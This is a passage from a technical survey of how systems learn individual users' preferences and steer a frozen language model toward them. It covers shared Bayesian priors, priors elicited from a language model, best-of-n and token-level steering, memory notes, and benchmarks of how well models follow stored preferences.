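The simplest improvement is to start new users at the average of earlier ones. Suppose brevity weights average 1.0 among earlier users, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The system then writes short replies for a new user from the beginning. If the user's first choice is the longer reply, the estimate falls only to 0.83. If the system had started from zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same choice would have moved the estimate to −0.40, and the system would have started writing longer replies.

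A system can also learn from earlier users which preferences go together. Suppose that people who like brevity tend to dislike warmth, with a correlation of −0.6 between the two weights. If both weights start at zero with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the shorter of two equally warm replies moves the brevity weight to 0.40 and the warmth weight to −0.24. A system that treated the weights as unrelated would learn nothing about warmth from that choice.

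An average doesn't help when people fall into opposing groups, as the labellers who disagreed about length did. Suppose that half of the earlier users have a brevity weight of 1.5 and half have −1.5. A mixture prior represents each group separately. If a new user chooses the shorter reply once, the probability that they belong to the first group is 82%. After a second such choice, it is 95%, and the expected brevity weight is 1.36. The single-user learner, which starts from a standard normal prior, reaches only 0.67 after the same two choices.

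The mixture fails in a different way for a user who doesn't care about length. Two choices by such a user will match half of the time, and the system will then put the probability that they have a strong preference at 95%. A useful prior must give some probability to users who fit none of the groups.

### CODuel

CODuel, which Puech and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts with no data and builds such a prior as it serves one student after another, each for a single session. It uses the same learner as in the short tutoring sessions, with seven weights per student. Six weights show how much the student likes each teaching persona, and the seventh shows how closely the student's choices follow a small model's ratings of how well each persona suits the question.

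**The prior.** After n completed sessions, the prior for the next student is

λ × (a broad Gaussian centred on zero) + (1 − λ) × (a mixture of up to 16 learned Gaussians).

Each learned Gaussian has its own centre, spread and correlations. CODuel refits them after every session and adds a new one when the broad Gaussian fits a student's choices better than any learned one. It keeps λ at or above 20/(20 + n), so the broad Gaussian makes up at least half of the prior after 20 students and at least a tenth after 180.

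After each choice in a session, CODuel updates every Gaussian in the mixture the way the single-user learner updates its one posterior. It then gives more weight to the Gaussians under which the student's choices were likely.

The broad part of the prior lets the system recover when a student is unusual. Suppose it holds a tenth of the probability and has a standard deviation of 1, while the rest sits in one tight group with a brevity weight of 1.5. If a student picks the longer answer three times in a row, the probability that they belong outside the group rises from 10% to about 78%. Until then, they mostly get answers that suit other students.

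The small model that rates the personas may misjudge some of them. After 20 sessions, CODuel learns a correction that turns the six ratings for a question into six better ones, and it refits the correction after every ten further sessions. CODuel thus uses earlier students' choices to learn about the questions rather than about the next student.

CODuel uses a **gate** to decide when the shared learner selects the answers. It also runs a second learner, which starts each student from the broad Gaussian and uses only that student's choices. Both learners predict every choice before the student makes it, and after each session CODuel compares their predictions over all the sessions so far. The gate opens only if at least eight sessions are complete and the shared learner's average advantage exceeds half a standard error. This test is lenient. If the two learners were equally good, the gate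 would open by chance about 31% of the time, but using the shared learner would then do little harm.

Only the broad part of the prior protects a single unusual student when sharing helps everyone else, because the gate makes one decision for the whole population.

### Results on TutorDuel

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on TutorDuel, their own benchmark, in which a language model simulates the students. Each test has 350 students with 24 questions each. In one test, each student is one of eight handwritten characters, such as a teacher preparing a class. The characters rotate, so each appears about 44 times. In another, every student has a different combination of seven traits, including tone and preferred length. The last also gives each student two quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

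To check the simulation, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. They agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, and the language model agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%.

The scores below show how much of the avoidable regret each method removed. Random pairs of personas score 0, and always showing the student's two best personas would score 100.

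| Method | Eight characters | Mixed traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of personas for everybody | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Each student learned alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Start from a shared average (HierTS) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel also came first when a different language model played the students, with scores of 53 to 59.

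Its advantage grew as more students passed through. In the first quarter of the run, its avoidable regret per student was 14% to 16% lower than without sharing, even though there was nothing to share for the first students. In the last quarter it was 27% to 31% lower. A few dozen earlier users seem to be enough for a noticeable benefit, at least with only seven weights to learn.

Puech and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the system at a time.

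| Change to CODuel | Effect on avoidable regret |
|---|---|
| No learned prior | 29% to 31% higher |
| One narrow group in place of the mixture | 9% to 30% higher |
| One Gaussian with learned spread and correlations | From 2% lower to 7% higher |
| No correction of the ratings | 2% to 4% higher |
| No looking ahead when choosing pairs | From 1% lower to 4% higher |
| No gate | Between 2% lower and no clear change |

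Almost all of the benefit comes from the learned prior, and most of that comes from describing how students vary around their average. The mixture helped only with the eight recurring characters, who do form groups. A single Gaussian did slightly better with students who each had their own combination of traits. It looks like the sensible first version to build, because one Gaussian over eight qualities needs only 44 numbers for the whole population and fits into the ordinary Bayesian update without any other change.

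Sharing also helped when sessions were short. On the students that Puech and colleagues used for development, it cut avoidable regret by 28% to 34% in nearly every combination of session length and consistency tested. The exceptions were sessions of three or six questions with students who chose very inconsistently, where the reduction was as small as 6%. Newcomers most need a good prior when sessions are short and noisy, but a prior built entirely from such sessions is poor.

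### When sharing does harm

With the eight characters, starting from a shared average was worse than learning each student's weights separately. HierTS and a similar method, Meta-TS, both scored 23, compared with 30 without sharing. Both methods learn the average student's weights from completed sessions and assume that individuals vary around that average by an amount set in advance. Retuning that amount with hindsight raised their scores to 24 at most.

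These characters had little in common. Only 7% of the variation in how much they valued the different answers came from them all liking certain personas, while 50% came from differences between characters. Among the students with mixed traits, the figures were 13% and 30%, and a shared average helped in that group.

If a prior is narrow and centred on an average that fits a user poorly, the system is slow to correct its estimate. In the earlier example, the two groups have brevity weights of 1.5 and −1.5. A user from the first group picks the shorter reply in about 20 of 24 comparisons. If the system starts everyone at zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, its estimate for this user reaches only 0.47 after those comparisons. With a standard deviation of 1, it would reach 1.27. A designer who is in doubt should make the prior wider than the one estimated from the data.

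The gate matters most when users' preferences have nothing in common. Puech and colleagues simulated a population whose weights were random in every direction. Without the gate, CODuel had 13% more avoidable regret than a learner that didn't share data between users, because it found patterns among earlier users that didn't apply to later ones. With the gate, there was no measurable difference. The other methods that shared data had 48% to 207% more avoidable regret than the learner that didn't.

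A prior can also go out of date when the population changes. Puech and colleagues tested a reference method that had complete information about the eight characters used in development and only had to work out which of them each student resembled. It scored 54 when those same characters asked about new topics. With new students it scored 23 to 33, and on the eight new characters it did worse than learning about each student separately. A company that launches a writing assistant for lawyers and then opens it to teenagers should expect a similar drop, and should update the prior with data from recent users.

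Even CODuel's good results come from students who resemble one another more than real users would. Each of the eight characters appears dozens of times, and when the researchers redrew that test with only about five different characters on average, the score rose from 48 to 55. The other students differ from one another but all come from the same template, so no student in these tests is completely unlike the rest of the population.

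The benefit of sharing also varied between kinds of student. CODuel scored 56 for an adult returning to study, while the best method that learned each student alone scored 33. For a student retaking the course, the scores were 29 and 25. An average gain can therefore hide users whom sharing barely helps. A designer could look for them by computing the gate's comparison separately for each kind of user.

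### Asking a language model for the starting weights

A new product has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ask a language model what a typical user would want. Weights have no natural units, so they ask about trade-offs instead. For a choice between trains and cars, for example, they ask the model to estimate how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute must be half the weight on a franc. The resulting weights become the centre of a Gaussian prior, which is then updated with the traveller's real choices.

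The seven datasets record choices between means of transport, cars, six-packs of beer and credit cards, and none involves text. On all seven, the method predicted people's first choices better than a prior centred on zero, by 5 to 40 percentage points. Asking the language model to predict the choices directly, with any past choices in the prompt, was never significantly better than the method and was up to 18 points worse.

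Arcanjo and colleagues express the value of the prior as the number of real people a company would have to survey to do equally well. Measured by the quality of its probabilities, the prior was worth between about 6 and 40 people. Measured by how often it predicted the right option, it was worth at most 6, except on the beer dataset. Once a survey had 25 respondents, its average was at least as good as the language model's guess on every dataset. The advantage in accuracy was also brief, and on three datasets it disappeared after a single choice by the user.

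Most of the prior's value came from general knowledge of the task. Telling the model a person's age, income and habits raised accuracy on everyday trips in London from 47% to 62%, but on most other datasets it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. This fits the results from PRISM, where GPT-4 did little better than guessing at predicting participants' choices from their self-descriptions.

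The language model was also far too confident. The researchers had to make its plausible range for each answer about 16 times wider before the prior could be updated from real choices at a normal speed. They eventually used the same fixed standard deviation for every weight.

For text, the hard part would be finding a unit for comparing features. The closest case in these experiments is the credit cards, where the published data disguise the actual fees and rates, so the model rated each feature from −100 to 100. The resulting prior predicted 63% of first choices between two cards, compared with 51% for the prior centred on zero. Reading time might work better as a unit for replies. A designer could ask a language model how many extra words a typical user would accept for a worked example or a friendlier tone, and convert the answers into weights relative to length. Even if this prior works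 no better than the one for credit cards, it takes only one question to produce, and the system can discard it after the first few dozen users.

### Too few people judge the same replies

Learning the dimensions themselves requires several people's preferences between the same two replies. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that most available datasets lack these, and that this leaves the problem without a definite solution. If one person prefers a short answer about kettles and another prefers a long answer about tax, their tastes may differ, or both may like short answers about kettles and long ones about tax. A researcher can tell only by showing both people the same pair. If only one user has judged a pair, that column in the table of choices fits any weights for that user, because the pair's scores can always be adjusted to match.

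Overlap isn't strictly necessary when a model computes the scores from the text, because the model must then give similar scores to similar replies. Lee and colleagues trained such a model on PRISM's real ratings, but their gain of 1.4 points suggests that this indirect evidence is weak when each person supplies about nine comparisons.

Simulated users can fill the table at little expense, and the study with 28 volunteers shows that the resulting dimensions can be somewhat useful to real people. But the dimensions can only capture differences that the simulation includes. For example, if GPT-4o is never told to play someone who wants worked examples, no dimension for worked examples will emerge.

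A table of real choices would not have to be enormous. If 200 people judged the same 100 pairs, they would make 20,000 choices, fewer than Ziegler and colleagues collected for summaries in 2019. The pairs would need to differ in many ways, and the raters would need to be as varied as the eventual users, because the bound Barreto and colleagues proved stops improving unless the number of raters grows.

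Named qualities largely avoid the problem. If a scorer already measures qualities such as brevity and warmth, the system can learn each person's weights from ordinary logs, even if no two people saw the same replies. The average, spread and correlations of those weights supply the prior. For a system that starts with a designer's list of qualities, other people's data are therefore most useful for setting the starting weights. A shared table of choices could later help find qualities the list has missed.

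## Making the frozen model follow the learned reward

A good estimate of the user weights helps only if it changes what the frozen model writes. Maximising the reward alone isn't enough, because a reward for brevity and warmth might be highest for "Hello, friend!" even when the user has asked how to descale a kettle. The frozen model's probabilities contain what it has learned about grammar, facts and staying on the question, so steering has to raise the reward without moving far from those probabilities.

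### The target

Let π(y) be the probability that the frozen model writes reply y, and p(y) the probability after steering. The distance between them is the average of log(p(y)/π(y)) over the steered replies, known as the KL divergence. It is zero when steering changes nothing. The aim is to maximise

average reward under p − β · KL(p, π),

where β sets the price of moving away from the frozen model. The best p is

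p*(y) = π(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Drift's scoring method starts from this formula, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r, as Drift does, and putting the result into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(p, p*).

Only the last term depends on p, and it costs nothing exactly when p equals p*.

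Suppose the model can continue a text in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the second has a reward one unit higher. With β = 1, the second gets a weight of 0.4 × e, or about 1.09, against 0.6 for the first, so its probability rises to 0.64. The objective is then 0.52, compared with 0.40 for leaving the probabilities unchanged and 0.08 for always writing the second continuation. The second continuation's probability would be 0.83 with β = 0.5 and 0.52 with β = 2.

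At β = 1, steering multiplies the model's odds of writing one reply over another by the user's odds of choosing it. If the model was equally likely to write the brief reply A and the warm reply B before steering, it will write A 73% of the time afterwards, because our user picks A 73% of the time. If the reward is reliable, this steering is too weak, since always writing A would please the user more often. A smaller β steers more strongly but leads to over-optimisation, where replies score well because of the scorer's mistakes.

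Steering also gets stronger as evidence builds up, even with β fixed. After the user chooses the shorter reply once, the estimated brevity weight is 0.40, which multiplies the odds of a reply one unit briefer by 1.5. After ten such choices, the weight is 1.63, which multiplies the odds by 5.1.

### Sampling several replies and keeping the best

Computing Z would require listing every possible reply, which is infeasible, so practical methods approximate the target. Best-of-n sampling does this by generating n replies and returning the one with the highest reward, and it needs only the model's text output.

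In the example with two continuations, best-of-two returns the better one unless both samples are the worse one, which happens with probability 0.6². The better continuation therefore appears 64% of the time, almost the same as under the target with β = 1. With ten samples it appears 99% of the time. But best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. If the second continuation were better by just 0.01, ten samples would still return it 99% of the time, whereas its probability under the target would be barely above 0.40.

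*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) corrects this by drawing one of the n replies at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β). As n grows, the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, ten samples guarantee a divergence of at most 0.03. If β is 0.25, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 130 samples.

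Ordinary best-of-n is often good enough. In worked examples from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), its win rate was close to the best achievable at the same distance from the original model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared it with a close approximation of the target, using 8,192 sampled replies per prompt. With both methods, the true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. For a new user, the quality of the learned reward probably matters more than the choice between the two methods.

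Best-of-n is limited mainly by what the model writes. It can't make any reply more than n times as probable as it was. If the model produces a brief and friendly answer once in twenty attempts, ten samples have only a 40% chance of containing one. The model can generate the samples in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for a single reply, but the company pays for all ten.

### Choosing the instructions before writing

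Choosing a persona avoids most of that computation. The system estimates how well replies written with each persona suit this user, picks the best persona and generates one reply. If the reward uses named qualities, the system can make these estimates from each persona's average scores. Suppose replies by a "plain and brief" persona average (1, 0) on brevity and warmth, and those by a "brief but friendly" persona average (1, 1). Our user's weights then give the two personas estimated rewards of 1.5 and 2.0. The system can calculate the averages from a few hundred earlier replies and use them for every user. However, it chooses the persona before generating the reply, which may still turn out long and cold.

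The system can also turn the weights into instructions in the prompt. For each weight that is clearly different from zero, say by twice its standard deviation, it might add a sentence such as "Keep replies short". This takes a few dozen extra tokens and lets the model produce replies it would rarely write by default. But an instruction may change the replies too much. For example, an instruction to be warm may produce three paragraphs of encouragement for a user with a warmth weight of 0.5, who wants only one friendly word.

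A designer can measure this effect in advance by having the frozen model answer a set of prompts under "slightly friendly", "friendly" and "very friendly", then scoring the replies. The average scores show how far each wording moves the reply, so the system can pick the wording that suits the user's reward weights.

Personas and instructions also combine well with best-of-n. Ten replies written under different instructions vary more than ten replies to the same prompt, which gives the reward function a better selection to score.

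### Adding reward to each token

With access to the model's token probabilities, a system can steer while the model writes. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, set out the general procedure. At each position:

1. The frozen model proposes its k most probable next tokens.
2. A reward model scores the text so far with each of these tokens added.
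3. Each token gets the score log π(token) + r(text so far + token)/β.
4. The system converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

T-POP works the same way, except that it adds the reward to each token's probability rather than its logarithm and always picks the token with the highest total.

The scoring step can fail because a reward learned from comparisons of whole replies may be meaningless for half a reply. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a reward model can give unfinished texts any scores and still fit its training data perfectly, because the data contain only finished texts. In an extreme case, it gives every unfinished text a zero and the finished one its true reward. The reward then affects only the last token, and the frozen model writes everything before it unguided.

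Hand-defined qualities have the same problem. Suppose the reply so far is "To descale the kettle," and the next word is equally likely to be "simply" or "first". The model ends up writing a brief reply 70% of the time after "simply" and 20% of the time after "first". But both unfinished texts are the same length, so they get the same brevity score, which can't be used to choose between the two words.

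The target determines the right score for an unfinished text, which is the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the frozen model might finish it. If a brief reply has a reward of 1.5, a long one has a reward of 0 and β is 1, this average is 3.4 after "simply" and 1.7 after "first". The system should therefore write "simply" with probability 0.67.

Nobody can compute that average exactly for real text, so the remedies estimate something close to it. Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on the beginnings of replies, cutting the preferred and rejected replies to the same length, keeping the original preference label, and repeating this for every length. With enough data, the difference between two scores reflects the chance that one beginning leads to a preferred reply and the other to a rejected one. On three text-generation tasks, this method worked better than earlier token-by-token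 methods and about as well as retraining the language model.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores an unfinished text by its best possible completion instead. This suits a system that will keep steering hard enough to reach that completion. In the kettle example, "simply" and "first" get the same score because both can still lead to a brief reply, so this score doesn't help a system that steers gently.

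One user's comparisons are far too few to train either kind of model. If the reward is a weighted sum of quality scores, a designer can instead train one predictor for all users, which estimates the finished reply's scores from its beginning. Multiplying the predicted scores by a user's weights and adding the results gives that user's expected reward. In the example, the expected rewards are 1.05 and 0.30, so the formula gives "simply" a probability of 0.68, almost the same as the exact answer.

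### Drift's decoding rule

Kim and colleagues avoid scoring unfinished text with a reward model altogether. Drift's quality scores are differences in log-probability with and without an instruction, and a language model supplies these for every possible next token. The new score of each token v is

log π(v) + (1/β) Σ wᵢ · [log q(v | sᵢ) − log q(v | s₀)],

where π is the large frozen model, q is a small one, and sᵢ and s₀ are the attribute and plain instructions. All the probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the small model gives the word "sorry" a probability of 0.10 under the empathetic instruction and 0.05 under the plain one. With a weight of 0.6 on empathy and β = 0.5, the large model's weight for "sorry" is multiplied by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

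If the same model serves as both π and q, and there is one attribute with wᵢ/β = 1, then log π(v) and log q(v | s₀) cancel, and the system writes exactly as the model would under the empathetic instruction. In this case, Drift does nothing that a prompt couldn't do. Unlike a prompt, Drift can also apply an instruction at partial strength, push away from one with a negative weight, and mix several in exact proportions.

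Generating each token takes one pass of the large model, plus one pass of the small model for each attribute and one for the plain instruction. Drift uses seven attributes, so it needs eight small passes. With an eight-billion-parameter large model and a one-billion-parameter small one, this roughly doubles the total computation, though the small passes can run at the same time as the large one. Best-of-ten would multiply the large model's work by ten. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, so in practice they usually come from the same family.

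Kim and colleagues tested the generated replies on their synthetic personas, with 100 training examples per persona. The table shows how often each method's replies beat those of the unsteered model.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 61–63% | 62–63% |
| Best-of-ten | 53–54% | 52–53% |
| ARGS (adds reward to each token) | 50–51% | 51% |
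| Retraining on the comparisons (DPO) | 52–53% | 51–52% |
| Retraining with a reward model (PPO) | 45–48% | 46–47% |

The lower and upper figures come from two judges, a reward model trained on thousands of examples per persona and a GPT model.

Drift had both a better reward and a different decoding rule from the best-of-ten and ARGS systems, so these results don't show that its way of steering is better than best-of-ten. The other two systems used a conventional reward model that had learned from the same 100 examples and predicted preferences poorly. Testing best-of-ten with Drift's own reward would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the decoding rule, but Kim and colleagues don't report that test. For the real people in PRISM, they show individual examples rather than win rates.

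Drift also makes the output less predictable, raising the average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues recommend excluding improbable tokens so that the extra variety doesn't bring in unreliable ones.

### Which methods suit a closed model

A developer who uses a proprietary model through a text-only interface can send prompts and read replies, but can't change token scores.

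| Method | Works through text alone | Work for one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | n replies, each scored once |
| Choosing a persona | Yes | One reply |
| Written instructions | Yes | One reply with a slightly longer prompt |
| Reward model at each token | No | One reply, plus k scorings per token |
| Drift | No | One reply, plus a small-model pass per attribute and one more, per token |

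For a closed model, a sensible default is to write the user's well-established preferences as instructions, sample perhaps four replies and return the one with the highest reward. A separate open model can score the replies.

### Storing a description instead of weights

A system that turns weights into sentences could instead store sentences from the start. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly do this. Their memory features save notes or summaries from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Users can inspect and delete saved notes.

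A summary written for a person to read may leave out details that would predict a user's choices. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, therefore train the summariser to write summaries that help predict those choices. In their method, PLUS, a language model with three billion parameters writes a short summary of a user's past conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to score replies. Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict users' choices from the current summaries. The summariser then learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when its summary leads the reward model to assign a higher probability to the user's actual choice.

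In one test, half the simulated users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. The untrained summariser wrote that one user "prefers short, factual information", which was irrelevant. After training, it wrote that the user wanted information about cats, not dogs.

On a harder dataset, where users value either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS predicted 69.4% of choices. A reward model without personalisation predicted 58.1%, VPL's vector of 512 numbers gave 58.4%, and a reward model that read the raw past choices reached 59.6%. A model given each user's true preference reached 69.1%, so the summaries contained practically everything useful. Summaries by the much larger GPT-4o, without this training, gave 59.3%. With four possible attributes instead of two, PLUS scored 62.1%, well below the 70.6% for a model given the true preferences.

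On PRISM's real users, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations, slightly more than the 59.8% predicted without personalisation, and it did poorly on people it hadn't trained on. Yet when GPT-4o was given the summaries of 308 such people before answering, its replies beat its default ones 72% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1.

The contrast between the two results should be treated with caution because the replies were judged by a reward model given the participants' survey answers, not by the participants themselves. A summary might also improve replies for reasons unrelated to the person, for instance by making them more specific. Generating each participant's replies with someone else's summary would test this.

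### Clarify, act and correct

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, which is designed for agents that fetch objects or buy products. PAHF builds up notes while the agent works, whereas PLUS trains its models in advance. Each round of PAHF has three steps.

1. The agent looks up notes relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks a question such as "Which drink do you prefer?" and saves the answer.
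2. It acts on the request and the notes.
3. If the user corrects the action, a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference. If so, it rewrites the most similar existing note or adds a new one.

Liang and colleagues tested the loop with 40 simulated users in a household and 20 in an online shop. The agent first learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agent practised and took a test again.

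| Success rate | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shop, first test | Shop, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. Once it had saved a note, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous and stopped asking, even though the note was out of date. A note such as "favourite drink: Coke" doesn't record how sure the agent should be or when the user said it. A Bayesian learner with a forgetting factor becomes less certain over time and would eventually ask again.

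Corrections account for most of PAHF's success in these tests. Questions add only one to three points to the final success rates, though they also prevent mistakes in the first rounds. Liang and colleagues prove that, after a change, an agent without corrections keeps making mistakes in a constant share of rounds, while one that updates at its first error makes at most about one mistake per change. They assume that a correction reveals the right action, which is realistic for a choice of drink but less so for prose, where users often reject a text without saying what they want instead.

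### How well models follow written preferences

Saving a sentence helps only if the model uses it correctly. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,300 preferences of 100 synthetic users, with conversation histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Replies generally fitted the users' preferences less well as the history grew, and when users implied a preference instead of stating it. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which had followed the preferences best to begin with.

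When the history was short enough for a model to handle easily, one sentence reminding it to recall the user's preferences helped about as much as more elaborate methods. For longer histories, finding the five most relevant past exchanges and repeating them next to the question worked better. In a smaller test, Guo and colleagues compared this retrieval with Mem0, a system in which a language model writes notes as the conversation goes on. Both scored about 4.5 out of 5 for awareness of directly stated preferences. When users revealed a preference only gradually, through several experiences, Mem0 scored 4.3 and retrieval 3.7.

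Notes were less useful when a preference changed without the user saying so. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and then wanted direct frameworks, but she mentioned only the new job. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct reply out of five 52.8% of the time. The benchmark keeps only questions that five other models got wrong without the history, so accuracy on ordinary questions would be higher. All 25 models chose the reply that fitted the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

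Newer models had the same difficulty. On 200 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. Showing them only the relevant conversations didn't help, which suggests that finding the right passage isn't the problem. When the models wrote notes first and answered from those, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0%. But when the user stated the change in one added sentence, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

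Real people's preferences do sometimes change like this after life events. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 participants for 13 weeks. Participants had linked six preferences to each planned life event, and after 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

Models also apply preferences where they don't belong. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations with the same stored preference and the same request, where the preference should guide the reply in only one of the two. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, but in the second situation has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told this user to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop. Eight recent models followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and gave appropriate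 replies to both in only 4% to 18%. With a stricter instruction, GPT-6 Astra gave appropriate replies to both in 27% of pairs, up from 18%.

*BenchPreS* (2026) found a similar pattern with formal messages. Models that followed preferences more often when they were appropriate also followed them more often when they weren't, as if each model had one overall strength for all preferences.

Choosing between finished replies seems easier for models than writing the right one. When Claude Opus 5 picked from four ready-made replies, it got both situations right in 66% of pairs, compared with 9% when it wrote its own. The scoring rules differ, so the true gap may be smaller. A system could still use this difference by writing one reply with the stored preference in the prompt and one without, then asking the model which fits the situation.

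### What words hold and what weights hold

Text is the right form for facts and exceptions. "Is allergic to nuts", "writes for a manager who hates jargon" and "likes short replies, except about medication" each take one sentence, but no weight on brevity or warmth can represent them. The user can read a sentence and correct it if it is wrong. A change the user states takes effect immediately, whereas a weight can take dozens of comparisons to change sign.

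Weights are better for matters of degree. Our user's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 2.0 for worked examples, so an example is worth including even if it makes the reply one unit longer. The sentence "likes short replies and worked examples" doesn't show which preference is stronger. Weights can also follow changes that the user never mentions. The new chief executive might not tell the assistant that she wants direct answers, but she would start choosing them.

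The system can also use its uncertainty about the weights to choose what to ask next. After ten choices that involved only length, for example, it could ask about warmth. A list of notes doesn't show which preferences are most uncertain. PAHF asks when it has no relevant note, which works for a favourite drink but doesn't show whether one mention of brevity is enough evidence of a preference.

Neither form solves the problem of context by itself, since a single weight applies to every task, just as a note does. But a weight at least only influences the output, so the frozen model's own judgment can override it, whereas a note such as "drinks only hand-poured coffee" reads like a rule.

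### Using both

A combined system can store facts, rules and exceptions as notes and tastes as weights. Suppose the notes include the fact that our user descales with citric acid because the smell of vinegar upsets the dog. When the user asks about the kettle, the system puts that note in the prompt, has the frozen model write four replies, and uses the weights to choose a brief one with a friendly word. This works through a text-only interface.

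The notes and the weights can also correct each other. Before a user has made any choices, a language model can read the notes and propose starting weights, as *Agentic-Priors* does for travellers. If a note reads "prefers short replies" but the estimated brevity weight has become clearly negative, the system can ask the user whether the note still holds. The answer can explain the mismatch, for example that the longer replies are for a new colleague. A comment such as "shorter, please" should update the weights and, if the user means it as a standing rule, the notes.

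However, written instructions can stop the system from learning the user's weights. If every prompt contains "Keep replies short", all the candidates will be short, and the brevity weight will stay the same even if the user's taste changes. To prevent this, the system can occasionally write one candidate without the instruction and show it beside the best of the others. It should also score the instruction's effect before steering further, because combining an instruction to be brief with a reward that favours the shortest replies can make the answer too short to be useful.

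## How fast adaptation can be

The precision formula from Bayesian logistic regression sets a limit on how quickly a new user's choices can add up to accurate weights.

### The fewest comparisons for accurate weights

A comparison adds p(1 − p)z² to the precision of a quality's weight, where z is the difference between the two replies on that quality and p is the predicted chance of the user's choice. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the comparison adds at most z²/4.

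Suppose every weight starts with a variance of 1 and the designer wants to cut it to 0.2. The comparisons must then raise each weight's precision, the inverse of its variance, from 1 to 5. If the two replies in a comparison differ by one unit on a single quality, the comparison adds at most 0.25 to the precision of that quality's weight, so each weight needs at least 16 comparisons. A model with d qualities needs at least 16d, or 96 for six qualities, which would take someone who makes five choices a day at least 19 days. Even then, each weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, almost as large as our user's warmth weight of 0.5.

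### Why replies improve sooner

The figure of 96 applies when replies differ by one unit, but they can differ by more. Doubling a difference quadruples z², but it also makes the choice more predictable. A two-unit difference therefore gives 3.3 times as much information as a one-unit difference when the weight is 0.5, but only 1.2 times as much when the weight is 1.5. Replies can also differ on all six qualities at once, in combinations that change from pair to pair, so each choice provides information about every weight. This lowers the minimum from 96 to 16, although predictable choices raise it to 30 or more for a typical user.

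A system can also write better replies long before it knows the weights accurately, because it only needs to know roughly which direction to go in. If each weight still has a variance of v, choosing among candidates by the estimated weights captures about √(1 − v) of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. This assumes that the candidates vary equally on every quality. With six qualities and one-unit differences, the best case is:

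| Comparisons | Variance of each weight | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 96 | 0.2 | 89% |

The first six comparisons bring as much as the next ninety.

A good prior greatly reduces the number of comparisons still needed. If earlier users' weights vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 0.5, a new user's weights start with a variance of 0.25, or a precision of 4. Raising the precision to 5 then takes at least 24 comparisons instead of 96.

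### UserAlign: one reply out of twenty

UserAlign, the dinner system by Pădurean and colleagues, doesn't need accurate weights because it only looks for the best of 20 replies to one question. GPT-4o writes ten of the replies from the question alone and the other ten after listing interests that different people might have.

UserAlign assumes that users choose without error, so each choice rules out half of all possible directions for the weights, though earlier choices may already have ruled out some of these. If brevity and warmth are the only features with weights, choosing the brief reply A over the warm reply B rules out every combination in which warmth has the larger weight. Choosing A over C, which is neither brief nor warm, rules out negative weights on brevity and leaves three eighths of the original directions. If the user then prefers E, which is both brief and warm, to A, one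 eighth remains.

For each comparison, UserAlign picks two replies. The first is the one that looks best under the current estimate of the user's weights. The second is the one that could beat the first by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. When the second could beat the first by no more than a set margin, UserAlign stops and returns the first.

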